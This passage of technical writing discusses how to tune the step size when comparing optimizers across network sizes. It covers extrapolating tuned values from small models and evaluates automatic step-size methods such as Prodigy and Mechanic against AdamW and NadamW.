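When a full search on a large network would take too much compute, an experimenter can search a narrower range. In the experiment on mixture-of-experts layers, the researchers tried step sizes a factor of two apart on a small model, then tuned the large model with values from one eighth of the small model's best step size up to that step size. With both AdamW and Muon, the large model did best at half the small model's best step size, so reusing the small model's values would have made the step size twice as large as the best one found.

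*Dobb* (2026) searches for the best step size at only four small sizes. It fits a parabola at each size, with the same curvature for all of them, lets the best step size follow a power law, and extrapolates to models with 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters. Sharing the curvature means each size needs fewer runs, but it assumes that all sizes are equally sensitive to the step size, which neither Wortsman and colleagues nor Lourie and colleagues found.

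Xin found that a trend through the best settings at the two smallest sizes overshot the best product of step size and weight decay at the largest size, by a factor of 1.3 for ordinary Muon and 1.5 for the variant. Using the extrapolated values raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the variant. Xin warns that these increases are comparable to the variant's whole advantage of 0.0051. However, they mostly cancel because both methods got worse, and the variant would still have been ahead by 0.0045. A comparison can be valid despite imperfect tuning if the errors are similar on both sides, but the experimenter can only know this by testing other values at the largest size.

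### Methods that set the step size automatically

Some optimizers choose the step size during training rather than through a separate search. Many start from the formula D/(G√K) and estimate its unknown quantities as they go. Distance over Gradients, for example, replaces D with the greatest distance the weights have moved from their starting point so far.

Kasimbeg and colleagues tested these methods on eight tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition, with the same settings for every task. With the default settings from each method's paper or code, only one method reached the target accuracy, and only on a single task. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an error between 30% and 39% with these methods, compared with 22.6% with NadamW, a variant of AdamW.

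The researchers then searched 200 combinations of the remaining settings, such as weight decay and warm-up, for one that worked well across all the tasks. The two best methods, Prodigy and Mechanic, now reached the target on four or five tasks, but were still no better overall than AdamW and NadamW tuned by the same kind of search. Removing the step size from the search did not make it noticeably easier to find good values for the other settings. The methods still needed a schedule that lowers the step size towards the end of training, so the experimenter had to choose the training length in advance.

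AdamW and NadamW used one step size for all eight tasks, so a well-chosen default can work for very different networks. This somewhat supports fixed-step comparisons with optimizers of this family, but it is weaker evidence for SGD, which does not adjust for the size of the gradient.

An automatic method gives a third curve, the error at the step size it chooses for each network. This curve lies above M(n), and the gap could also change with network size. Kasimbeg and colleagues did not vary network size within a task, so their results don't show whether it does. An experimenter can check for this by multiplying the automatic step size by a third and by three at each network size. If either change helps the wide network but not the narrow one, the method has not tuned them equally well.
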